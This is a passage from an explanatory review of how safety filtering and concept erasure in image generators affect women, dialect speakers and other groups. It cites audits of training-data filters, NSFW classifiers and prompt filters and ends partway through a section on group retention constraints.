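Filtering sexual images out of an image generator's training data removes more pictures of women than of men, and the generator may then draw fewer women. It is much less certain that filtering makes a generator worse at drawing bodies. Concept erasure, which edits a generator after training, often damages harmless concepts that resemble the erased one, but there is little evidence on whether it damages pictures of some groups of people more than others.

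### The DALL·E 2 filters

The best evidence on training data is OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), which describes how the company prepared hundreds of millions of captioned internet images to train its image generator. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred examples of each and adding human labels for difficult cases. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all the harmful images, even if they also caught many harmless ones, because teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy.

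To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version generated more men than women, while the filtered version generated almost only men. Since the two versions differed only in their data, the men's lead in the unfiltered version is a baseline gap, and the increase in the filtered version is an added gap. OpenAI gives no counts for these images, so the size of the added gap is unknown.

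OpenAI then measured the effect on the whole dataset by counting words in the captions. The filters had judged only the pictures, but the captions gave a rough idea of who was in them. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been more likely to misjudge pictures of women.

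These percentages are too small to explain the pictures of CEOs on their own. If captions had mentioned women and men equally often before filtering, women's share would have fallen to

0.86 ÷ (0.86 + 0.94) ≈ 48%

A drop from 50% to 48% would hardly explain, by itself, why pictures of CEOs went from mostly men to almost all men. The filters may have removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator may have exaggerated a small change in the data. An average over all captions can't distinguish between these explanations.

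### How OpenAI corrected the imbalance

OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training, as De Min and colleagues did after deleting people's pictures. Unlike OpenAI's method, theirs requires a group label for every image.

OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and calculated

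weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier assigns an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Images that resemble what the filters removed therefore count for more.

This works only because the classifier is crude. Filtering does not change how common the surviving images are relative to one another, so a perfect classifier would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but not reproduce the filters' exact decisions.

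With the new weights, the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" shrank from 14% and 6% to about 1% in either direction. After OpenAI trained the filtered GLIDE model further with these weights, the model's pictures for the prompts that had shown bias became much closer to the unfiltered model's.

Reweighting is meant to make the filtered data match the unfiltered data, so it removes the gap that filtering added but leaves the gap that was already there. A generator that drew mostly male CEOs before filtering should still do so after reweighting. Reweighting also can't restore kinds of pictures that the filters removed entirely. If they removed every picture of breastfeeding, for example, there would be none left to give more weight to.

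OpenAI measured who appears in the data and in pictures generated from prompts that don't specify gender. These measurements do not show whether the filtered model drew women less well when asked to draw them, since a model could draw too few female CEOs by default and still draw them well on request.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company removed fewer images for this next version. OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. People in DALL·E 3's pictures tended to be white, young and female by default. The model also changed in other ways, so this doesn't show what the looser filters did, but it does show that filtering sexual content doesn't always leave a generator drawing mostly men.

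Looser filters can also harm women. An early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced suggestive pictures from harmless prompts, and OpenAI noticed this most with women. One prompt described a woman called Sarah with her mouth open in shock. Removing sexual images can therefore protect women from being sexualised, but it can also reduce the number of ordinary pictures of them, so a developer has to measure both effects.

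### Filters that match pictures to captions

Developers also filter images for quality, which can widen the same gap between women and men. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied a filter that keeps a picture only if CLIP, the model described earlier, rates it as close enough to its caption. Developers used this kind of filter to build LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

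Hong and colleagues applied the filter to 12.8 million captioned pictures from CommonPool, a public collection scraped from the web, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They compared how often pictures associated with different groups passed the filter.

For gender, they ran Amazon's face analysis software on a sample and examined about 11,000 pictures that contained a single face. Pictures of people the software labelled male outnumbered those of people it labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. A second method of estimating gender gave a similar result, with 28% of pictures of men passing the filter and 25% of pictures of women. Among people the software judged to be under 20, however, pictures of girls and young women passed more often than those of boys and young men.

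To study sexual orientation and gender identity, the researchers searched the captions for identity terms. Captions containing "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed much less often than those with other identity terms. Captions that mentioned women had a high pass rate, 61%. This is consistent with the result for faces, because a caption that mentions a person is more likely to describe its picture than average web text is.

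The filter also favoured Western material. English captions passed 48% of the time, and the next highest rates were mostly for other Western European languages. Most of the country domains with the lowest pass rates were non-Western. Part of this gap comes from language. CLIP was trained on English captions, and the differences between countries were smaller when Hong and colleagues looked only at English text.

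Pictures that CLIP associated with Asian people passed least often, followed by those it associated with white, Latino and Black people, so the results for race don't simply favour the majority. Among Black people, the gap between men and women was also large, with pass rates of 35% and 29%.

These results are weak evidence about harm removal because the filter checks whether a picture matches its caption, not whether it is harmful. A separate filter for sexual content ran first, but Hong and colleagues did not test it for bias between groups. Some websites also have better captions than others, so a group's pass rate depends partly on where pictures of that group appear.

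The filter did remove sexual text, although it wasn't designed to. The researchers found 211 sexually explicit captions in a sample from websites classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. Only 11 of these (5%) passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pictures and captions. Pornographic captions may therefore explain some of the low pass rate for words such as "lesbian", as with the C4 blocklist.

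Hong and colleagues trained no image generators, so their study shows a change in the data but not a loss of capability. But if a nudity filter removes more pictures of women than of men, and a quality filter then does the same, the generator learns from fewer pictures of women than either filter alone would leave.

### Did filtering make Stable Diffusion worse at anatomy?

A popular claim is that removing nudity from the training data made Stable Diffusion 2 and 3 worse at drawing human bodies. It became prominent in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* (2024) describes how users who asked for pictures of people got monsters. 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever* mentions mangled hands and women with upside-down bodies, and notes that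 other models had largely solved such problems.

The bad pictures are well documented, but their cause is not. In its model card for *Stable Diffusion 3 Medium*, Stability AI states that it used synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data". This confirms that it filtered the data, but not that it removed nudity or that doing so harmed the model. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) describes rigorous filtering of sexual and nude images for Stable Diffusion 2.

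*Ridiculed Stable Diffusion 3 release excels at AI-generated body horror* (2024) reports that fans of AI images blamed the mangled bodies on the removal of adult content. Techzine called this speculation.

Users supported their explanation by comparing models. In *Girl lying on the grass*, a discussion on the model's download page, DIOcheng reported that the older SDXL model could draw a girl lying on grass and version 3 could not. Another user replied that version 3 was very good at drawing things other than people. If that is right, something affected human figures in particular, as we would expect if the data lacked pictures of bodies. But people also notice a misplaced arm more easily than a misplaced branch. The two models also differ in architecture and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of removing nudity.

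The explanation is still plausible, because clothes hide how limbs join the body and a strict filter may also remove harmless pictures of swimmers, dancers or people lying down. OpenAI's filters removed mostly harmless images, so this kind of loss can happen. If the loss did affect how well a model draws bodies, it might affect women more, since pictures of women are more likely to be removed. The many distorted pictures of women that users posted don't establish that difference, because users chose both what to ask for and what to share.

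To test the claim, researchers would need to train the same generator with and without nude images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this test in *No Safe Dose*. They assembled about 7.9 million captioned images, of which a safety classifier flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. Keeping everything else the same, they trained one generator on the original collection, one on the collection without the unsafe images, and others on versions with a larger share of unsafe images, up to 9.6%.

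Filtering did not worsen any of three measures of image quality: how closely the pictures as a set resembled real photographs, how well they matched their captions, and how much people would be expected to like them. The researchers tested this on 30,000 pictures that each model generated from ordinary captions. This is good evidence that removing a small share of unsafe images need not damage a generator.

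The study provides much less evidence about anatomy. The unsafe images covered nine categories, including nudity, weapons and disasters, and the quality measures were averages over all kinds of scenes. The training images also came largely from two other image generators, FLUX and Midjourney. A model trained on their pictures can learn how bodies look from generators that may themselves have been trained on nudity. A developer who filters photographs from the web would not have this advantage.

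The benefit of filtering was also limited. Removing unsafe images from the training data reduced the share of generated pictures that were unsafe from 20.6% to 16.6% in a test where nine in ten prompts asked for harmful content. With harmless prompts, the share was about 1% with or without filtering. Schramowski found that steering Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from unsafe content while it generated pictures worked better than the data filtering in version 2 alone. Developers may therefore be able to get more protection while removing fewer pictures of people.

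No controlled comparison appears to have tested the anatomy claim directly. OpenAI's two GLIDE models would have been suitable, but OpenAI reported who appeared in the pictures, not how well the models drew them. A good test would also include a third model trained with the same number of images removed at random. Raters could count errors in pictures of clothed people of different sexes, ages and body types, in poses such as lying down or swimming.

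### How concept erasure works

Developers can use concept erasure to remove a trained image generator's ability to draw nudity without retraining it from scratch.

A generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture appears. A text encoder, usually part of CLIP, turns the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. At each step, the generator's cross-attention layers use these embeddings to steer the picture toward the prompt.

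Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe two main ways to edit the weights. The first is to train the generator further so that it treats the unwanted prompt like a harmless one. In simplified form, training minimises

‖ new model's output for the erased concept − original model's output for the replacement ‖²

The replacement can be an empty prompt or a more general concept. For example, a method called MACE replaces sexual and violent concepts with "a person in a neutral and safe situation". After training, a request for the erased concept produces something close to a picture of the replacement.

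The second way is to calculate the new weights directly. Suppose that W₀ is the original table of weights in a cross-attention layer, e is the embedding of the erased concept and r is the embedding of the replacement. The developer looks for new weights W such that

W e = W₀ r

The smallest change to the weights that achieves this also alters the layer's output for every other concept c whose embedding overlaps with e:

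change for c = (e · c ÷ ‖e‖²) × change for e

If all embeddings have the same length, the term in brackets is the cosine similarity between the two concepts. Suppose a developer erases "nude person", which has a similarity of 0.8 to "woman in a swimsuit" and 0.3 to "man in a suit". The output for the woman then moves 80% as far as the output for the erased concept, and the output for the man 30% as far. Real methods add terms to limit changes to other concepts, which a later section discusses, but these terms can't fully separate concepts that the encoder represents in nearly the same way.

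Erasure could therefore affect women more if the encoder places "woman" closer to nudity than it places "man". This is plausible because research cited by OpenAI shows that models trained on images and text tend to sexualise women and girls.

### Damage to nearby concepts

Two studies from 2025 measured how much erasure damages concepts the developer wants to keep. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested five erasure methods on Stable Diffusion with more than 100 concepts. They erased a concept such as "cat" and then asked for similar ones, such as "tiger". They used at least ten prompts per concept and made ten pictures for each.

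*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six erasure methods with 5,056 prompts. The prompts combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "a small red metallic chair", and the researchers made four pictures for each. They checked all the concepts they had not erased, whether or not these were similar to the erased one.

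Both studies used CLIP to judge whether a picture contained what the prompt asked for. The table shows the share of pictures that did, for the four methods both studies tested. The figures from Amara and colleagues are for visually similar objects.

| Method | Erased concept (Amara) | Similar concepts (Amara) | Erased concept (Saha) | All other concepts (Saha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 85% | 93% | 92% |
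| UCE | 42% | 83% | 30% | 67% |
| MACE | 16% | 66% | 29% | 55% |
| ESD | 25% | 66% | 33% | 54% |
| AdvUnlearn | 9% | 64% | 25% | 55% |

Every method made the generator worse at drawing concepts it was supposed to keep. UCE, which calculates the new weights directly, did the least damage in both studies, but in the test by Amara and colleagues it left the erased concept in 42% of the pictures. Saha and colleagues found that accuracy fell most for the concepts closest to the erased one, as expected from the geometry.

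The pictures also became uglier and more distorted. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on human feedback to rate pictures on how few visible errors they had. After they erased "cat", the rating fell from 88 out of 100 to between 72 and 75, depending on the method. Pictures of animals sometimes had misaligned body parts. Eleven people from the researchers' own institution compared 50 pairs of pictures made with and without erasure, and generally preferred those made without it.

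This shows that erasing one kind of body can distort similar ones, at least for animals, but not that erasing nudity distorts clothed people. Amara and colleagues' main results are about animals, objects and artists' styles. They also tested some explicit concepts, but reported a single score that combines successful erasure with damage to other concepts. Saha and colleagues left people out of their test.

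Erasure can also move an attribute from one object to another. After erasing "couch", Saha and colleagues asked for pictures of pairs such as a blue couch and a potted plant. According to CLIP, the couch's attribute appeared on the other object in 35% of pictures from the original model and in 52 to 61% after erasure. If the same happened with people, the skin colour or clothing described for one person could appear on another, but we can't tell from this study whether it does.

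The damage depends heavily on the prompts. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *EMMA*, erased the same 79 kinds of object with five methods, including UCE, MACE and ESD. Models edited with these three methods still drew randomly chosen other objects correctly in 88 to 93% of pictures, compared with 94% for the original model. For objects similar to the erased ones, the range was 75 to 86%. Saha and colleagues found much lower accuracy for the same three methods. Wei and colleagues used simple prompts that only named the object, which may explain much of the difference.

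### What erasing sexual content does to people

EMMA is more useful than the other two studies for questions about people because it reports results by gender and ethnicity after unsafe content is erased. Wei and colleagues erased seven concepts one at a time, including "sexual", "violence" and "self-harm". They then checked whether the generator could still draw safe concepts that resemble the erased one, such as intimacy for "sexual".

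To measure bias, they compared pictures from neutral prompts, such as "a person walking down a street", with pictures from prompts that named a group. The gender score is

similarity of "person" to "man" − similarity of "person" to "woman"

averaged over many pictures. A positive score means that the generator's default person looks more like its men than its women. The scores for ethnicity compare the default person with white people and with Black or Asian people in the same way. The table gives the averages for all seven unsafe concepts, with similarity measured by CLIP.

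| Method | Unsafe content absent | Similar safe concepts drawn | Gender score | Black score | Asian score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 63% | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| CA | 60% | 59% | 0.011 | 0.032 | 0.026 |
| ESD | 81% | 48% | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| UCE | 62% | 62% | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| MACE | 81% | 57% | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

Erasing unsafe content harmed similar safe concepts much more than unrelated ones. ESD lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points for similar concepts but by only 3 points for everyday objects. The trade-off depends on the method, since MACE removed as much unsafe content as ESD and did less than half the damage. A fifth method, FMN, did far worse on a newer version of Stable Diffusion, where it cut accuracy for similar safe concepts from 73% to 24% and still produced almost as much unsafe content as the original model when the prompt named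 the concept.

The changes in bias were small and inconsistent. All four methods in the table moved the default person further towards men, by 0.001 to 0.006. But when Wei and colleagues compared the pictures by structure instead of with CLIP, the gender score rose for CA and MACE and fell for ESD and UCE. The ethnicity scores rose for some methods and fell for others.

Wei and colleagues conclude that erasure often amplifies bias, and that ESD consistently does so for both gender and ethnicity. Their own figures contradict the claim about ESD and ethnicity, because ESD's scores for Black and Asian people were no higher than the original model's in any of the five domains they tested, which also included objects and celebrities. But bias can still be visible when the score is low. In one of their examples, after ESD had erased "clock", the people drawn from a neutral prompt clearly looked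 more like the men than the women, although the score was below 0.1.

As with OpenAI's pictures of CEOs, these scores measure which people the generator draws by default, not how well it draws each group. The loss on similar safe concepts measures retained capability better, but Wei and colleagues do not break it down by gender or ethnicity. Researchers could combine the two by requesting the same harmless scene with different people, such as a Black woman or a white man, before and after erasing only nudity. They could then count how often the picture matches the request.

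Such a test should include harmless pictures that show bare skin, such as those of breastfeeding, childbirth, surgical scars and skin conditions, since these are closest to what the developer wants to remove. Women would probably lose more from a ban on the first two, and patients from a ban on the others. Some developers may accept that loss. OpenAI listed nudity in a medical context among the outputs of early DALL·E 3 that broke its content policy. A medical illustrator would see its removal as a loss of service, but the model was supposed to lose that ability under OpenAI's rules.

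EMMA does not cover body type or disability. OpenAI reports that DALL·E 3 tends to draw people who match conventional ideals of beauty, and that it associates blindness and deafness with particular objects that may not represent disabled people well. OpenAI does not attribute either problem to removing nudity, and both could come from pictures and captions on the web. To find out whether removing nudity makes these problems worse, a developer would need to compare the same generator before and after the change.

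## Do the filters around image generators block some dialects and bodies more?

Some filters around image generators flag harmless prompts more often when they are written in certain dialects, and some flag harmless photographs of women more often than those of men. The size of both gaps varies widely between filters, and a few filters show almost no gap. There is much less evidence about fat, pregnant and disabled people. The largest comparison by skin tone goes against the common claim that filters rate darker-skinned bodies as more sexual.

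### Where the filters sit

Developers can filter at three points. A prompt filter checks the user's request and can reject it before the generator runs. A guardrail acts during generation, by altering the embeddings that represent the prompt or by steering the picture at each step. An image filter checks the finished picture and can withhold it or replace it with a black one.

Services combine these in different ways and with different strictness. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four generators with harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up buildings in the game Minecraft. DALL·E 3, which has both a prompt filter and an image filter, refused 18.5% of them through OpenAI's developer interface and 51.7% through ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter settings. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which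 has only an image filter, refused 2.0%, but it responded safely to only about a fifth of harmful prompts.

On harmless prompts related to sex, refusal rates ranged from 7.5% for Stable Diffusion to 68% for Google's Imagen 3. Everyday rates would be lower, because the researchers kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. They did not report results by group, but with differences this wide, a gap between groups in one filter is a poor predictor of the gap in another.

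### Three prompt filters and five dialects

The main evidence on dialect is the 2026 audit by Kim and colleagues. They started with 4,616 prompts in Standard American English (SAE), of which 2,400 described harmless scenes and 2,216 harmful ones. GPT-5.4 translated each prompt into African American English (AAE), Chicano English, Singlish, Indian English and Jamaican English.

The researchers ran all the prompts through three filters: NSFW-T, a small open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt's embedding with those of known harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation tool. The table shows the share of prompts each one flagged.

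| Filter | SAE | AAE | Chicano | Singlish | Indian | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts* | | | | | | |
| NSFW-T | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 21.3% | 15.7% | 8.0% |
| LatentGuard | 3.8% | 8.1% | 2.8% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| OpenAI | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| *Harmful prompts* | | | | | | |
| NSFW-T | 71.6% | 88.1% | 76.1% | 74.1% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| LatentGuard | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 34.6% | 41.7% |
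| OpenAI | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 28.5% | 29.8% | 25.4% |

The prompt filter NSFW-T flagged twice as many harmless prompts in African American English as in Standard American English, and nearly three times as many in Chicano English. But it flagged only half as many in Jamaican English as in Standard American English, so it does not flag every nonstandard variety more often.

NSFW-T also caught more of the harmful prompts in AAE. In both SAE and AAE, the share of harmful prompts it flagged was 56 percentage points higher than the share of harmless prompts it flagged. It therefore distinguished harmful from harmless prompts about equally well in the two dialects, but acted as if its threshold were stricter for AAE. The gap fell to 32 points in Chicano English, where the filter was worse at telling them apart, and rose to 65 in Jamaican English.

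LatentGuard wrongly flagged roughly twice as many harmless prompts when they were written in AAE or Singlish. It also flagged harmful prompts in dialect at higher rates. Kim and colleagues describe this as over-flagging, but the filter is meant to flag harmful prompts, so the higher rates mean better protection.

OpenAI's tool also missed more harmful prompts in regional varieties of two other languages. It flagged 32% in Standard German and 24% in Bavarian, and 28% in Modern Standard Arabic and 25% in Egyptian Arabic. The rates are low in every variety partly because the researchers' harmful set included 400 prompts for logos and cartoon characters, which a tool for detecting abuse, sex and violence may not be meant to catch.

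### What the typo control shows

A filter might flag dialect simply because the text is unusual. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random spelling errors to each SAE prompt until CLIP's embedding of it had moved as far from the original as the embedding of the dialect version had. A search procedure raised or lowered the number of errors until the two distances matched, and the researchers repeated the test with five sets of random errors. They then calculated

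effect specific to dialect = change in flags with dialect − change in flags with typos

Writing harmless prompts in Chicano English raised the NSFW-T filter's flag rate by 28.17 points, while adding matching typos lowered it by 0.12, a difference of 28.29 points. Typos changed this filter's flag rate on harmless prompts by less than half a point for all five dialects, so unusual spelling alone cannot explain the gap.

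Typos did affect the other two filters, LatentGuard and OpenAI's tool. They raised LatentGuard's false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, which accounts for most of that rate's increase in AAE. They also account for 2.8 points of the 4.6-point drop in the share of harmful Jamaican English prompts that OpenAI's tool caught. Dialect itself had a large effect only on NSFW-T's false positives and on how many harmful prompts NSFW-T and LatentGuard caught.

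The control has two weaknesses. The researchers matched distances in CLIP's embedding space, but NSFW-T does not use CLIP, so a typo and a dialect phrase that are equally unusual to CLIP may not be equally unusual to the filter. Typos also leave a prompt's tone unchanged, whereas the translations often made it more casual. The SAE prompts were dense lists of photographic terms. The Chicano English version of one prompt changed a train's "headlights and interior lights glowing" to "headlights and inside lights all glowing and stuff", a phrase with nothing specific to Chicano English, and NSFW-T's score rose from 0.15 to 0.93.

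The audit did not include a casual SAE version of each prompt, which would have shown how much of the gap comes from informality. It is therefore good evidence that NSFW-T penalises informal wording, but weaker evidence about dialects as their speakers write them. The AAE result is still believable because it agrees with the earlier findings on text classifiers trained on biased labels.

The back-translation check by Kim and colleagues, described earlier, suggests a simple remedy in which a developer could translate prompts into SAE before filtering them and still send the user's own words to the generator. OpenAI's tool classified the back-translated prompts the same way as the originals in 98.9% of cases. Real dialect may be harder to translate than text that another model wrote, so native speakers would need to test the remedy first. The researchers instead retrained a filter on balanced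 data, which the next section covers.

### Guardrails that act during generation

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the generator's own output differed by dialect. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 without any guardrail and had two image classifiers score the pictures for harmful content. Average scores for dialect prompts were within two points of those for SAE prompts. On one classifier, pictures from harmful prompts averaged 9.6 out of 100 for SAE and between 9.8 and 11.2 for the dialects.

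This shows that dialect hardly changed how harmful the pictures looked, but the generator may still have served some dialects worse than others. DialectGen, an earlier benchmark that the researchers cite, found that dialect words make generated pictures worse. That gap exists even without the filters, so removing them would not close it.

The researchers then added two guardrails in turn. PromptGuard attaches a trained set of numbers to the prompt's embedding to pull the picture away from harmful content. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is Schramowski's steering method, described earlier.

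With PromptGuard, 20% of pictures from harmless SAE prompts moved clearly away from the request, compared with 40 to 50% of those from dialect prompts. With SLD, the share was 1% or less in every dialect, but SLD also provided much less protection. As measured by one classifier, 78 to 88% of the harmful pictures from dialect prompts were still harmful with SLD, compared with 1 to 9% with PromptGuard. Because SLD changed so little, it had little room to treat groups unequally. The comparison therefore does not show that steering (SLD) is fairer than altering the prompt's embedding (PromptGuard) at the same level of protection.

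The published typo results cover only the three prompt filters, so it is also unclear whether PromptGuard reacts to dialect or to any unusual wording. Indian English raised PromptGuard's damage by almost 20 points but barely affected NSFW-T's false positives.

These shares rely on the rough CLIP measure described earlier, and no person checked the pictures. But PromptGuard did more damage in every dialect than in SAE at all six cut-offs the researchers tried. At the strictest cut-off, the difference was only 4 to 8 points. A picture that no longer matches the request is a loss for the user, whether the cause is censorship or poor image quality.

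The larger limitation is that the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, dates from 2022, and newer ones often use stronger language models to interpret prompts. The researchers also could not test the filters inside commercial image services, because the companies keep them private. The closest substitute they tested, OpenAI's moderation tool, blocked almost no harmless prompts in any dialect. The audit therefore shows that a filter can penalise dialect heavily, but not that the services most people use do so.

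### Women's bodies

An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), giving providers a legal reason to filter pictures of bodies. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that the ban requires adequate safeguards against sexual images made without consent.

The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) is the best-known evidence that such filters sexualise women. Two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell to other companies for moderation. Microsoft's classifier rated a photograph of a pregnant belly as sexually suggestive with 90% confidence, and a US National Cancer Institute picture showing how to examine a breast as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence. Amazon's labelled the second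 picture "explicit nudity", which is at least partly accurate, unlike Microsoft's label.

One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, also photographed himself. Microsoft's classifier scored him below 22% for "raciness" when he was bare-chested, 97% when he wore a bra, and 99% when the bra was held beside him. He was the same man in each picture, so the bra raised the score. This may explain why the classifier rated women in underwear so much higher than men in underwear, but it is little evidence of how the classifier treats women in other clothes.

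The investigation found striking examples but did not report overall error rates for women and men. Microsoft said its initial results did not suggest more false positives for women. No published study appears to have repeated the test on current versions of the three companies' classifiers.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, made a more systematic comparison using three open classifiers. They tested the classifiers on about 11,000 captioned pictures from the web and about 11,600 pictures of everyday scenes, and treated all the pictures as harmless. One of the classifiers, the safety checker supplied with Stable Diffusion 1.5, compares a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 17 undisclosed concepts and blacks out the picture if it is too close to any of them. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier flagged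 as sexual or otherwise unsuitable.

| Classifier | Women, web pictures | Men, web pictures | Women, everyday scenes | Men, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

CLIP-classifier had by far the widest gap. The researchers hid random parts of each picture to find out what raised the classifier's score, and it was usually a woman's face. In one picture, the score depended on a woman's face even though the man beside her had much more bare skin. This suggests the classifier learned to treat femininity itself as a sign of sexual content.

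The true error rate is probably lower than 18.5%. Leu and colleagues mention that some of the flagged pictures had a "more sexually explicit tone", so some flags may have been correct. The everyday scenes are a fairer test, and in those the classifier still flagged women more than six times as often as men.

The most relevant result for image generators comes from a test of Stable Diffusion's own checker, which treated women and men almost alike. In everyday scenes, its error rates for women and men were both close to its 1.1% rate for pictures without people. Many of its errors were unrelated to bodies, such as mistaking sausages, bananas and doughnuts for sexual content. However, the test used photographs, and a generator may show women in more revealing clothes than photographers do.

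*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) reports how often a detector of sexual content flagged generated pictures of people, by gender and race, and warns that such detectors may themselves flag women too often. A higher rate for women could mean that the generator drew more bare skin, or that the detector was more likely to flag the same amount of skin on a woman. People would have to label the pictures to separate these two causes.

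Some of the difference in how filters treat women and men is deliberate policy. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation for a commercial classifier, lists "female nipples" as explicit content. A filter that follows such a rule without error will still block some pictures of women while passing similar pictures of men. To remove this difference, the developer would have to change the rule rather than train the filter to be more accurate.

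### Skin tone, age and other bodies

All three classifiers flagged pictures of lighter-skinned people more often than pictures of darker-skinned people. Among the web pictures, CLIP-classifier flagged 8.4% of those showing lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of those showing darker-skinned people, while Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 5.2% and 1.6%. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, even though only 1,048 of the pictures showed darker-skinned people. But Leu and colleagues did not adjust for gender, clothing or pose, so the pictures of lighter-skinned people may have included more women or more swimwear. The result is evidence against a general bias towards rating darker skin as sexual, but not strong evidence of the opposite bias.

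Stable Diffusion's checker also flagged 9.1% of the web pictures of children under 15, but only 4.0% of the pictures of adults aged 30 to 64. Many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. A developer may accept this error, because failing to block a sexual picture of a child is far worse than blocking an innocent one.

The evidence on fat people and on pregnancy and birth comes from a small audit of finished services. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) gave 161 prompts about people and stigmatised subjects to five commercial generators, three of them from Stability AI. The generators moderated about 24% of the 805 attempts in some way, usually at the prompt stage.

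- **Body size and skin conditions:** two of the generators withheld their pictures of "an obese person" as unsafe, and two withheld "a person with severe acne".
- **Birth and breastfeeding:** four of the five rejected the prompt for a breastfeeding baby. Only DALL·E 3 produced pictures of a person giving birth, and they were wrong.
- **Health:** four of the five rejected the prompt about anorexia.
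- **Nudity in art:** all five rejected any prompt that contained "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum.

The services appear to have relied on keywords, judging by the prompts they rejected immediately. Four of the five rejected "a pole-dancer", while all five accepted "mafia boss".

The results for obesity and acne are harder to interpret, because the services accepted the prompts and then rejected the pictures they generated. The image filter may have misclassified a picture of a clothed fat person as sexual content, or the generator may have drawn the person undressed. The user gets no picture either way, but the developer would need to fix the filter in the first case and the generator in the second.

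Riccio and colleagues did not repeat the prompts with different random starting noise, so a single unlucky picture could have caused a rejection. A better test would request pictures of thin, average and fat people in the same clothes many times, and have human reviewers check the pictures that the filter withholds. No audit appears to have measured how often image filters block harmless pictures of disabled people, and the same method would work for them.

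## How can a training objective protect every group's capability?

Training objectives for removing harmful content usually measure retained capability as an average over all harmless text, which can hide a large loss for a small group, as in the earlier unlearning example. A developer could instead limit how much capability each group may lose. No published study appears to have tested such a limit when removing harmful content, but researchers have tested a closely related approach on compressed models and several simpler remedies on classifiers and language models.

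### A limit for every group

Let H measure a model's harmful output, and let R_g measure how badly it does on harmless text or requests from group g. R_g could be the loss per token or the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and higher is worse. Under a group retention constraint, the developer trains the model to

minimise H(new model)

subject to R_g(new model) − R_g(old model) ≤ ε for every group g

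The old model is the model before the intervention, so the developer measures R_g(old model) once and treats it as fixed. The budget ε is the largest rise in R_g the developer will accept for any group.

Suppose group A supplies 95% of the harmless text and group B supplies 5%. An intervention raises the loss by 0.02 for A and 0.40 for B, and the budget is 0.05.

| | Group A | Group B | All text |
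|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Rise in loss | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.039 |
| Within a budget of 0.05? | Yes | No, 0.35 over | Yes |

The average loss increase is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039, so the model passes a test of the average but fails one that checks each group separately. If the increases are in nats per token, perplexity rises by about 2% for group A and 49% for group B.

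*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the average rise may be at most μ, a share α of the examples can each get worse by more than τ as long as α × τ is less than μ. With a limit of 0.05 on the average rise, almost one example in eight could get worse by more than 0.40. The proof assumes that no example improves. If some do, even more damage is possible under the same limit.

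### How the multipliers work

Training by small steps cannot apply a yes-or-no rule directly, so developers usually turn the limits into penalties. The combined objective is called the Lagrangian:
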